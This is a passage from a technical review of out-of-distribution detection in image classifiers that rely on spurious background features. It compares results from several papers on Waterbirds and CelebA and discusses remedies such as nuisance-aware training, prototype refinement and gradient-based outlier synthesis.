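At ρ = 0.5 and 0.7, every bird scores above the empty lake, so detection is perfect. At ρ = 0.9, the empty lake scores above a gull in a forest. If half the birds in the test set are on the rarer background, the AUROC drops to 50%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the birds also accepts every empty lake. If the test set had the same correlation as the training set, the AUROC would still be 90%, so the problem can go unnoticed when few test birds are on the rarer background.

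The score can also fall below chance. An empty scene may show more water than a photograph in which a bird hides part of the lake, and a classifier that relies on the background would then be more confident about the empty scene.

### What happened as the correlation rose

Ming and colleagues measured this on three tasks. For Waterbirds, their spurious (shared-nuisance) inputs were land and water scenes without birds. Their non-spurious inputs came from SVHN (house numbers), LSUN and iSUN (both scenes). The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for the energy score, with AUROC in brackets, both in per cent and averaged over four runs.

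| Unfamiliar pictures | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9 (88.5) | 74.2 (81.0) | 74.4 (79.8) |
| iSUN | 19.7 (91.9) | 43.2 (91.8) | 57.4 (82.5) |
| LSUN | 22.6 (90.8) | 43.3 (90.1) | 52.7 (84.6) |
| House numbers | 15.3 (95.7) | 25.5 (95.6) | 43.9 (93.3) |

The empty land and water scenes were the hardest to detect at every correlation. The classifier's accuracy on familiar images fell only from 96.9% to 94.7% as ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so ordinary validation would have shown little sign of the detection problem.

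The rise in FPR95 for empty scenes from 59.9% to 74.4% is weak evidence by itself, because the standard deviation across runs was about 12 points. The digit task gives a clearer result. Ming and colleagues placed the digits 0 and 1 on four background colours and used other digits on the same colours as spurious inputs. FPR95 was 5.4% when the colours were unrelated to the digit, and 30.5% when 90% of each digit's images had one of its two usual colours. On CelebA, FPR95 for bald men hardly changed, from 70.2% at a correlation of 0.7 to 71.3% at about 0.8, but that is a narrow range of correlations.

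The predicted labels suggest why the detector missed these pictures. The Waterbirds classifier labelled 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds and 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds. On CelebA, where grey hair was correlated with being male, the classifier gave the label "grey hair" to 86.5% of the bald men.

Ming and colleagues then compared scores on classifiers trained with strong correlations. The next table gives FPR95 in per cent, first for spurious inputs and then for non-spurious ones. The Gram score is another feature-based method that checks whether products of feature values stay within the range seen in training.

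| Score | Digits | Waterbirds, ρ = 0.7 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0 / 3.2 | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 |
| ODIN | 38.1 / 1.9 | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 |
| Energy | 30.5 / 7.7 | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0 / 0.0 | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 |
| Gram | 4.3 / 0.1 | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score nearly eliminates errors on pictures with new backgrounds, but it still misses 69% of the empty land and water scenes. Feature-based scores help with spurious inputs mainly on the digits. On CelebA, the energy score does better than either feature-based score.

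### A proof that confident mistakes exist

Ming and colleagues also give a theoretical account. The label y is +1 or −1, with probability η of being +1. The object's features z_inv and the background's features z_e follow

z_inv ~ N(y μ_inv, σ²_inv I), z_e ~ N(y μ_e, σ²_e I)

The object's mean and variance are the same in every environment e, while the background's can differ. One might hope that training on several environments would force a classifier to ignore the background. The first result is that it need not. If there are no more environments than background features, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, there is a direction p such that

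pᵀμ_e / σ²_e = β in every environment

Finding p means solving one linear equation per environment, and p has enough entries for a solution to exist. The best weight on the background reading pᵀz_e is then 2β in every environment, so a classifier can use the background and still pass a test for invariance.

Now take an unfamiliar picture whose object features give no evidence for either class. Under this classifier,

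P(y = 1 | x) = s(2β pᵀz_e + log[η/(1 − η)])

where s is the logistic function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The background reading can take any value, so for any confidence level there is an unfamiliar picture that reaches it. A classifier that used only z_inv would give such a picture a probability of 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

The theorem proves that these pictures exist, but not how common they are, which depends on how strong a signal the background provides. Suppose the classes are equally common and the background reading for waterbirds averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The reading's sign then matches the label 93% of the time, and a typical lake with no bird gets a confidence of s(4.5), or 0.99. If the average is 0.3, the sign matches 62% of the time and the typical lake gets 0.54.

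Another result gives a condition under which training would favour the background. With equally common classes, a classifier that uses only pᵀz_e has a lower risk than the best object-only classifier in every environment where

σ_e β > ‖μ_inv‖ / σ_inv

Each side is a signal-to-noise ratio, so the condition holds when the background is a cleaner signal than the object, as colour was in Coloured-MNIST. The theory concerns the classifier's output, so it can't explain why the Mahalanobis score also fails.

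### Outputs that follow the background, representations that carry it

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the comparison on Coloured-MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA with correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. MSP became worse at detecting shared-nuisance inputs as the correlation rose, sometimes falling to chance or below, and the other output-based scores followed the same trend. The Mahalanobis score was steadier but often poor, and on Waterbirds it could do worse than MSP even with a strong correlation. It scored at least 98% on house numbers for both Waterbirds and CelebA.

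Zhang and Ranganath's absolute scores differ from those of Ming and colleagues partly because they chose different hair colours for CelebA. Their Mahalanobis score also uses only the penultimate representation, whereas Ming and colleagues combine all layers, which requires some unfamiliar pictures for tuning. Zhang and Ranganath also found that regenerating Waterbirds with another random seed could change the baseline scores drastically, so a difference of a few points between papers means little.

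Output-based and feature-based detection fail for different reasons. Output-based detection fails because the classifier's output f(x) depends mostly on the background z, so f(x) ≈ g(z). An empty lake and a waterbird on a lake then get similar outputs, and a stronger correlation between background and label makes this worse. Feature-based detection fails because the representation contains information about the background no matter how strong that correlation is. The representation of a boat on a lake then matches those of familiar pictures in every feature that describes water.

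The first explanation fits the rise with ρ and the labels that classifiers give to empty scenes, but it can't be complete. At ρ = 0.5 the background is useless for labelling birds, yet 59.9% of the empty scenes still passed as familiar in Ming and colleagues' test. Ordinary training never shows the network a picture without a bird, so it doesn't teach the network to give such pictures low confidence. The first explanation also doesn't directly predict that detection of non-spurious inputs should get worse. That probably happens because many iSUN and LSUN scenes look somewhat like land or water, and a classifier that relies on the background would respond to that. The detector missed fewer house numbers, which look less like either.

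To test the second explanation, Zhang and Ranganath predicted the nuisance from the representations of ordinary classifiers. The AUROC was 92% for Waterbirds and 85% for CelebA at ρ = 0.7, and 93% and 88% at ρ = 0.9. A representation that contained only the label could reach no more than about 70% at ρ = 0.7, so the networks had kept extra information about the nuisance. The AUROC also changed little between the two correlations, which fits with the steadiness of the Mahalanobis score. Ming and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of CelebA representations had shown men and women well mixed within each hair colour, but a two-dimensional plot can leave out information that a predictor finds in the full representation.

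*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) further supports treating the two failures separately. A version of the Mahalanobis score that ignored the classes detected unfamiliar inputs as well as the original, which suggests that the score doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence.

More recent measurements show the same split on two-class tasks, but not on larger ones. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested existing scores with a ResNet-50. UrbanCars has two classes of car, and both the background and a second object are correlated with the class. The animal task has 24 classes and uses two other animals as unfamiliar inputs. The ImageNet task has 100 classes and uses pictures that contain only a misleading clue, such as a bird feeder with no bird. The table gives AUROC in per cent for shared-nuisance inputs.

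| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Max logit | 62.2 | 45.3 | 38.4 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |

The three output-based scores do worse than chance on CelebA and UrbanCars. The Mahalanobis score does much better than they do on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but worse on the tasks with many classes. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, raising the correlation from 50% to 90% hurt output-based scores more than feature-based ones, as the first explanation predicts. Fine-tuning the network on the bird pictures generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. This may be because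 fine-tuning discards features that would help to recognise a boat but don't help to tell birds apart.

### Would a perfect density estimate solve the problem?

Zhang and Ranganath themselves raise an objection to the second explanation. If the representation contains the information that distinguishes boats from birds, a perfect estimate of the density of familiar representations should detect the boat, even if the representation also contains a lot of information about the background. If the representation is a pair (s, z), where s describes the object and z the background, its density is p(z) p(s | z). If no familiar picture has the boat's value of s, this density is zero, however common the lake background is.

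One explanation is that a detector's estimates have errors in practice. When familiar and unfamiliar pictures differ in only one dimension out of many, the detector has to model that dimension very accurately without knowing which one it is. If the pictures differ in many dimensions, an error in one of them matters less.

Extra nuisance dimensions can do harm even without estimation error. The objection assumes that the density at the boat is exactly zero, but Gaussian densities never reach zero. Suppose the representation of one familiar class has n independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A boat differs from this class by 4 standard deviations in one dimension and matches it in the rest. The Mahalanobis score uses the exact density here, so there is no estimation error. For familiar pictures, the squared distance averages n with a standard deviation of √(2n), and the boat's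 difference adds 16 on average.

| Dimensions | Familiar pictures, mean ± standard deviation | Boats, mean ± standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 17 ± 8.1 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 26 ± 9.2 | about 95% |
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 116 ± 16 | about 77% |

The boat differs from a bird by the same amount in every row, but variation in the other dimensions adds noise to the total distance and hides the difference. A detector that used only the relevant dimension would stay at 99.5%.

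The same dimensions help when the background is new. If an indoor cat also differs by 1 standard deviation in each of the other 99 dimensions, its squared distance rises by another 99 and the AUROC exceeds 99.9%. Ming and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds, where the Mahalanobis score missed 0.8% of pictures with new backgrounds and 69.4% of those with familiar ones.

Estimation errors make detection even less reliable, because real representations are not Gaussian. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that feature vectors vary strongly in length, which severely violates the Gaussian assumption. Rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection with the Mahalanobis score across 44 models. In Coloured-MNIST, each label includes both digits, so its representations can form two clusters, and a single Gaussian fitted to both puts its highest density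 in the gap between them. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that features extracted from a full image often encode backgrounds and other spurious correlations, which can cause detectors to miss more unfamiliar images.

One response is to cancel the variation that all classes share. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that the ordinary distance often fails on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the familiar classes. It proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. In the 100-dimensional example, this would remove the noise from dimensions that don't distinguish the classes. It would also remove what makes the boat different, unless that difference lay in a direction that separates waterbirds from landbirds.

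With only two classes, a single direction separates their means, and the relative distance depends only on the representation's position along that direction. A linear classifier uses the same position to choose between the classes, so the relative distance behaves like an output-based score. That would explain why the relative distance scored 59.4% on Waterbirds in the 2025 comparison, close to the 62.3% for MSP and far below the 90.2% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

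## Building a detector that ignores the nuisance

Zhang and Ranganath's remedy changes how developers train the classifier and leaves the detection scores as they are. They call it nuisance-aware detection. It has two versions:

1. For an output-based score, such as MSP or energy, train the classifier with NuRD's weights, p(y)/p(y | z).
2. For a feature-based score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, use the weights and add the joint-independence penalty.

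The second version minimises

E⊥ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ I⊥(z; [r(x), y])

where f(x) is the classifier's output and r(x) its penultimate representation. In both versions, developers also weight the validation loss and keep the model for which it is lowest.

When the nuisance is an image border, the second version is the same as NuRD. When the nuisance has only a few values, such as water and land, Zhang and Ranganath use a simpler critic that predicts it from the representation and the label. The penalty is the average of ln[c/p(z)], where c is the probability the critic gives to the true value z. With two equally common backgrounds, the penalty is ln 1.8, or about 0.59 nats, if the critic always gives the true one a probability of 0.9, and zero if the critic can only guess.

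### Why output scores need only the weights

Weighting stops the classifier from using the background as evidence for either kind of bird. In the earlier example at ρ = 0.9, the classifier's confidence was 0.90 for an empty lake and 0.50 for a gull in a forest. With ideal weights, its confidence is 0.90 for every bird and 0.50 for the empty lake, as if it had trained at ρ = 0.5.

Zhang and Ranganath justify the weights with NuRD's guarantee, which is that a classifier that performs well on every member of a nuisance-varying family cannot base its answers on the background alone. But every picture in the family shows a bird, so the guarantee doesn't cover pictures without one, such as an empty lake. They therefore say only that a robust classifier is more likely to detect such pictures, which has to be tested by experiment.

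### Why feature scores also need the penalty

With weighted training, the final layer learns to ignore the background, but the representation can still contain information about it. Zhang and Ranganath measured how well 100 small decision trees, trained together, could predict the nuisance from the representation. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Training | Digits, ρ = 0.7 | Digits, ρ = 0.9 | Waterbirds, ρ = 0.7 | Waterbirds, ρ = 0.9 | CelebA, ρ = 0.7 | CelebA, ρ = 0.9 |
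|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100 | 100 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 88 |
| Weights | 100 | 100 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 85 |
| Weights and penalty | 91 | 96 | 74 | 74 | 67 | 72 |

The weights alone make almost no difference. The penalty removes some of the information, but far from all of it.

A feature that describes only the lake cannot help to distinguish a boat from a duck on the same lake, but it does add variation to the distances. Zhang and Ranganath express this with entropy, the average amount of information in a variable. If a representation r is independent of the nuisance, adding a feature g(z) that depends on the nuisance raises the entropy:

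H(r, g(z)) = H(r) + H(g(z) | r) > H(r)

For two equally common backgrounds, the increase is one bit.

The representation has to be independent of the nuisance in the weighted data. Requiring independence in the original data would remove much of the information about the bird, as it does with DANN. This would also make a detector less accurate, because it needs the bird's features to distinguish a bird from a boat.

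### Why the penalty includes the label

A simpler penalty would require only marginal independence, r ⊥ z, and ignore the label. Zhang and Ranganath give an example where this isn't enough. The label y and the nuisance z are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the input contains both. The representation is limited to one number. Unfamiliar inputs have the same range of z, but their y lies between −1 and 0.

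Consider this representation:

r = y + z if the sum is at most 1, and y + z − 1 otherwise

For familiar inputs, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of z, so r and z are independent. For unfamiliar inputs, r lies between −1 and 1 and is positive half the time. A familiar input with y = 0.1 and z = 0.2 has r = 0.3, and so does an unfamiliar one with y = −0.4 and z = 0.7. A detector that used the exact density of r for familiar inputs would catch the unfamiliar inputs with negative r but couldn't distinguish the rest from familiar ones, for an AUROC of 75%. The same detector would reach 100% if r = y.

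Joint independence rules out the bad representation, because r reveals z exactly once y is known.

The example proves that marginal independence allows bad representations, but not that training would produce them. This r is also independent of y, so it is useless for predicting the label. Training a classifier with the simpler penalty would favor r = y, which also satisfies the penalty. The experiments are better evidence, because on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, Zhang and Ranganath got worse results with marginal independence than with joint independence.

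### Results on three tasks

Zhang and Ranganath tested their method on Coloured-MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA at correlations of 0.7 and 0.9, using the same number of training images for each correlation. They used a four-layer network for the digits and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for the other two. The validation set had the same correlation as the training set, and the test set was balanced. Most results are averages over five runs.

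Weighting improved detection of shared-nuisance inputs with MSP, ODIN and max logit on all three tasks, at both correlations. With the energy score, detection improved on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on the digits. Zhang and Ranganath infer that the largest logit became better at separating familiar digits from unfamiliar ones, but the combination of both logits did not.

On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, weighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9% over four runs. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain is roughly twice its standard error. Zhang and Ranganath call the gain statistically significant, but it is only marginally so.

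Better detection didn't always come with more accurate classification. At ρ = 0.9, weighting raised accuracy on balanced test data from 49% to 76% on the digits, from 85% to 89% on CelebA and from 89% to 91% on Waterbirds. But on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, accuracy was 93.1% without weights and 92.9% with them. A classifier can rely less on the background without changing its average accuracy if gains on the rare pairings offset losses on the usual ones.

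The weights and penalty together significantly improved the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds at both correlations and on CelebA at 0.7. On CelebA at 0.9, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether they helped.

These experiments used the recorded nuisance. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath also tried using the image border instead and got similar detection and accuracy, with and without the penalty. That is encouraging for developers without metadata, but Waterbirds suits this approach because a single scene fills each picture. They suggest the representation from an untrained network with random weights as another possible substitute when such representations cluster by nuisance.

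Undersampling did about as well as weighting for output-based detection on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, but it was worse for feature-based detection and for accuracy.

### Side effects and costs

Developers have to choose a training method that suits the detection score they use. The next table gives AUROC in per cent for inputs with an unfamiliar nuisance (blue digits for Coloured-MNIST and house numbers for the other two tasks). Each cell lists the result for MSP first and the Mahalanobis score second.

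| Task | ERM | Weights | Weights and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ρ = 0.7 | 73.6 / 99.5 | 96.4 / 98.5 | 94.3 / 65.0 |
| Digits, ρ = 0.9 | 85.0 / 99.9 | 93.2 / 99.0 | 94.6 / 92.3 |
| Waterbirds, ρ = 0.7 | 97.0 / 98.4 | 97.1 / 97.2 | 90.6 / 100 |
| Waterbirds, ρ = 0.9 | 91.5 / 99.0 | 96.3 / 98.5 | 69.8 / 100 |
| CelebA, ρ = 0.7 | 94.5 / 99.7 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 86.8 / 100 |
| CelebA, ρ = 0.9 | 94.1 / 99.8 | 93.2 / 99.7 | 86.6 / 100 |

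On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, the penalty lowers MSP's AUROC to 69.8%, while the Mahalanobis score on the same networks has a perfect AUROC. The penalty seems to have harmed the classifier's confidence much more than its choice of label, since these networks still label 90.0% of balanced test images correctly, compared with 90.9% for the weights alone. Zhang and Ranganath instead attribute the drop in AUROC to optimisation difficulties that produce a worse classifier.

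Removing background features didn't make house numbers harder to detect on Waterbirds or CelebA, even though those features can help when the background itself is new. However, house numbers look very different from birds and faces. A new background in an otherwise ordinary bird photograph would be a harder test.

Coloured-MNIST is the exception for the Mahalanobis score. Each class contains both 0s and 1s, so a single Gaussian fits it badly. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that colour reduces this problem by letting the network place more of a class in one cluster, which pulls the Gaussian towards that cluster. Removing colour would then make the fit worse. They don't expect the penalty to cause this harm when the object fully determines the label.

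The penalty also leaves much of the nuisance in place, as the decision trees showed. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more would improve detection. The obvious way to remove more is to increase λ, but NuRD became unstable on Waterbirds when Puli and colleagues raised it to 5.

Absolute scores on Waterbirds depend heavily on the seed that generated the pictures, so Zhang and Ranganath also tested three more seeds. Again, weights improved output-based detection, and weights with the penalty generally improved feature-based detection.

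Training with the penalty takes a lot of compute because the critic trains for two epochs between consecutive classifier steps. On CelebA, with 5,548 training images and 100 epochs, the critic makes nearly 9,000 passes through the data, assuming batches of 128. Runs took between several minutes and several days, depending on the experiment. The finished classifier doesn't need the critic, so it runs as fast as one trained without the penalty.

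### Detection with domain-generalisation methods

Ming and colleagues had already tried to improve detection by training with domain-generalisation methods, which train a model on several environments so that it works in new ones. The table gives the energy score's AUROC, in per cent, for shared-nuisance inputs. The last two rows are Zhang and Ranganath's own results.

| Training | Waterbirds, ρ = 0.7 | CelebA, ρ ≈ 0.8 |
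|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| IRM | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| REx | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| CDANN | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| ERM, Zhang and Ranganath | 82.1 | – |
| Weights, Zhang and Ranganath | 86.9 | – |

None of the five methods clearly beat ERM. In Ming and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, the largest gain was 1.9 points, while the scores had standard deviations of 3.5 to 6.2 points across four runs. All six classifiers also had similar accuracy on familiar images, between 96.1% and 96.7%.

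Weighting gained 4.7 points over its own baseline. But Zhang and Ranganath copied the other scores instead of rerunning the methods, and differences between versions of Waterbirds can be large. Weighting's lead of 3.9 points over group DRO is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failures partly to how the environments were formed. Ming and colleagues split the data by nuisance value, and IRM and REx do not work with that split, as the earlier example of red and green digits showed.

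Group DRO may have had a similar problem. Ming and colleagues describe its groups as combinations of label and background, the usual choice. But they based most of their code on a public library that, according to Zhang and Ranganath, requires every environment to contain all the classes, so the groups may have been the backgrounds alone. Minimising the worst loss over mixtures of such groups prepares a classifier for a change in the proportion of water and land images, but not for a change in which birds appear on each background.

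Even with the right groups, group DRO can leave confidence too low for output-based detection. Suppose one group's pictures are so unclear that its average loss cannot fall below 0.5 nats. Reducing the other groups' losses below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.61, then does not improve the group DRO objective. An output-based detector needs clear pictures of birds to score well above an empty lake, which scores 0.50. With weighted training, higher confidence in the correct label continues to improve the objective in every group.

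### Does the argument against CDANN apply to the penalty?

CDANN's condition, r ⊥ z given y, allows the same representations as joint independence. Zhang and Ranganath prove that it also leads to the same predictor. By Bayes' rule, on any member D of the family,

p_D(y | r) ∝ p(y) ∫ p(r | y, z) p_D(z | y) dz

CDANN's condition means that p(r | y, z) = p(r | y), which can move outside the integral. The remaining integral of p_D(z | y) equals 1, which leaves

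p_D(y | r) ∝ p(y) p(r | y)

Nothing on the right depends on D, so the predictor is the same on the training distribution as on the randomised one.

Zhang and Ranganath then use this result to argue against CDANN. Because joint independence can discard useful information (Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues), they conclude that CDANN's predictor is worse for detection when the score depends on good predictions.

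That is consistent with their first version, which uses weights alone. But their second version imposes the condition they criticise. In the earlier fog example, this condition would leave a feature-based detector with no features of the bird to distinguish it from a boat.

One defence is that a feature-based score needs representations in which unfamiliar objects look different, not the best possible predictions, so losing some accuracy may be acceptable if it reduces variation from the background. How much accuracy is lost depends on how strongly the nuisance affects what the picture shows of the object. In Waterbirds, each bird appears whole on either background, so a representation of the bird alone satisfies joint independence and loses almost no accuracy. The loss could be much larger if one hospital's scanner produces sharp images and another's produces blurred ones.

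For the same reason, the theorem is a poor explanation of CDANN's result on Waterbirds, where imposing its condition does so little harm. The more likely cause is that CDANN's training enforces the condition imperfectly, while the unweighted loss still rewards using the background. Neither paper tests CDANN with a feature-based score, so we have no direct comparison of the two methods in the role where their theory is the same.

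### Features that the classifier never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using classifiers for detection at all. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from each other, but these need not separate those classes from anything else. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of the test images correctly, but its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

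Using networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues divide the errors of feature-based detection into two main kinds. The first comes from missing features. To measure it, they trained a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier made errors on difficult unfamiliar classes. They treat those errors as irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate some of the pictures that the linear one got wrong.

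The second kind comes from irrelevant features, which add variation to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best on a given set of unfamiliar pictures, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 combinations that worked best on one set of unfamiliar classes made the score worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot identify the irrelevant features without examples of what they want to detect.

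Shared-nuisance inputs are a partial exception. The features that describe a lake won't help to detect a new object on it, whatever that object is, so developers can remove them in advance. Nuisance-aware training therefore reduces the second kind of error for these inputs, but it doesn't identify irrelevant features of the object itself, such as a bird's pose.

NuRD also cannot supply features that a representation lacks. In Puli and colleagues' example, the number of legs is enough to tell cows from penguins. A representation that encodes only the number of legs can satisfy every condition of NuRD, but it would be useless for detecting a sheep in a familiar meadow, because the sheep would have the same representation as a cow.

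Output-based scores also measure uncertainty about the label, which can be high for a familiar picture and low for an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues tested how well these scores distinguish ImageNet pictures that contain objects from several classes from pictures of unfamiliar classes, and the AUROC was only about 60%. Across 14 models, output-based scores misclassified more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures as familiar at the usual threshold.

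Weighting removes one cause of false confidence, but it can make ambiguous familiar pictures harder to recognise as familiar. For example, a photograph of a duck may be so blurred that only the water is visible. Without weighting, a classifier trained at ρ = 0.9 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, and the detector accepts the picture as familiar. With weighting, the probability should be 0.5, the same as for an empty lake, so the detector flags both as unfamiliar. Asking a person to look at the blurred picture may be sensible, but flagging it lowers the AUROC.

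Better density estimates don't necessarily help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1). A detector that uses the exact density of familiar inputs has an AUROC of about 86%, because it also flags familiar inputs far below zero. A detector that flags only large values reaches 92%, even though its rule corresponds to a density model centred far below zero, which fits the familiar inputs very badly. The researchers found a similar effect in representations from a ResNet-50. As they replaced the estimated covariances with an identity matrix, the model fitted familiar pictures worse but detected unfamiliar ones better.

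Larger models learn more of the missing features, but slowly. With the largest model Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier still had an error of over 5% on difficult classes, and the best practical score did clearly worse. If developers use a classifier at all, Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes. They consider an extra "anything else" class the most natural correction, but it works only if its training examples resemble the inputs that will appear in use.

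None of their experiments involves nuisance-aware training, but their linear classifier would be a useful check for developers who have collected some unfamiliar pictures. If it cannot separate the unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, the representation probably lacks the necessary features, and a different score or a stronger penalty is unlikely to help.

### Keeping the pretrained features

One way to have more features is to keep a pretrained network as it is, since fine-tuning it on the bird pictures generally makes detection worse. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a detector, SPROD, that leaves the pretrained network unchanged and needs no record of the nuisance:

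1. Compute the representation of each training image, scale it to length 1, and average the results for each class. These averages are called prototypes.
2. Label every training image by its nearest prototype. Within each class, average the correctly labelled images and the mislabelled ones separately, which gives the class more than one prototype.
3. Reassign each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and compute the averages again.

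A new picture's score is its distance from the nearest prototype. In Waterbirds, the misclassified waterbirds should mostly be those on land, so each combination of bird and background gets roughly its own prototype. Unlike Zhang and Ranganath's method, SPROD keeps the background in the representation and compares each picture with familiar ones that have a similar background. This also reduces the variation that makes a boat hard to detect.

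On Waterbirds, SPROD had an AUROC of 98.8%. The nearest-neighbour score reached 98.6% with the same features, so the refined prototypes add little to the pretrained features on this dataset. They help more on UrbanCars, where SPROD reached 97.4% and the best existing method reached 91.8%. Converting SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities made detection much worse on the two-class tasks, although the features and prototypes were the same.

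The comparison covered 11 existing scores but not nuisance-aware training, and it used a larger network than Zhang and Ranganath did. It still raises doubts about whether the computationally demanding penalty is worthwhile when good pretrained features are available. Even with those features, SPROD had an AUROC of only 61.6% on CelebA and accepted 93.7% of the bald men as familiar at the usual threshold.

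## Detectors trained on synthetic outliers or built on vision-language models

Nuisance-aware training and SPROD both train only on pictures of birds. Outlier exposure also uses unfamiliar pictures, and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. If those pictures all show cats indoors, the classifier can recognise them by their backgrounds without learning to detect a boat on a lake as unfamiliar. It has to rely on whether a bird is present when the unfamiliar pictures show the same lakes as the bird pictures, but with no birds.

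Such pictures are hard to collect, so several methods make them from the training images by keeping the nuisance and removing or replacing the object. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes an early example, KIRBY, which cuts out the regions that most affect the classifier's prediction and fills the holes with background-like content.

### Damaging the pixels that matter most

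Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, uses the classifier's own gradients to find the object. The method, ASCOOD, turns a training image x into an outlier as follows:

1. Compute G = ∂z_c/∂x, where z_c is the logit of the true class. G measures how much a small change in each pixel value would raise that logit.
2. Keep the largest values of G, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Call the result G_inv. For Waterbirds, it keeps 10% of the values.
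3. Form the outlier x′ = x + αG_inv, with α large enough to destroy the selected parts of the picture.

To first order, adding the gradient raises the logit by α‖G_inv‖². This destroys the bird while making the network more confident that the image contains one, so the outlier is a hard example. Subtracting the gradient would also destroy the bird but would lower the logit, giving an easier outlier. On Waterbirds, α falls from 300 to 30 during training because the gradients are unreliable at first.

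The training loss is

−log p_y(x) + λ KL(U ‖ p(x′))

where U gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the second term is zero when the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.5 for each, the same confidence that ideal weighting gives an empty lake.

If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 for both a duck and its outlier, the gradient with respect to that logit has size 0.01 for the duck and 0.49 for the outlier. The outlier term then dominates training unless λ is small. To limit overconfidence, Regmi standardises the representation by subtracting the mean of its m numbers, dividing by their standard deviation and multiplying by a constant σ. The representation's length is then always σ√(m − 1), although the weights of the final layer can still grow.

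The paper writes the second term as KL(p ‖ U), but its argument uses the gradient of KL(U ‖ p). With KL(p ‖ U), the outlier's gradient would be only about 0.05, so training would correct confident mistakes slowly.

Regmi fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. For Waterbirds (ρ about 0.9), the unfamiliar inputs were scenes without birds. For CelebA (ρ about 0.8), where the label was grey or non-grey hair, they were bald men. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with FPR95 in brackets. SCALE is a score that rescales the activations of a trained network.

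| Training and score | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 77.2 (60.4) | 82.5 (56.0) |
| Ordinary, energy | 77.7 (59.2) | 82.5 (55.2) |
| Ordinary, SCALE | 91.9 (36.5) | 72.6 (75.8) |
| Outlier exposure with outside photographs | 92.6 (33.3) | 70.2 (100) |
| ASCOOD, MSP | 90.8 (24.1) | 83.3 (49.6) |
| ASCOOD, ODIN | 97.5 (11.4) | 86.5 (42.6) |

With MSP as the score for both, ASCOOD's training adds 13.6 points on Waterbirds, far more than the variation between runs, and 0.8 points on CelebA, which is within that variation. The rest of the gain comes with ODIN. The paper emphasises that the training needs no outside data, but the best detector does need it, because Regmi chose ODIN's pixel shift using a validation set of unfamiliar pictures.

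Classification accuracy hardly changed, at 93.6% against 93.7% on Waterbirds and 96.6% against 96.7% on CelebA. The loss allows a network to detect a bird and then use the lake behind it to decide which kind it is. To also label gulls in forests correctly, developers still need weights or another method from the earlier sections.

### Do the gradients find the bird?

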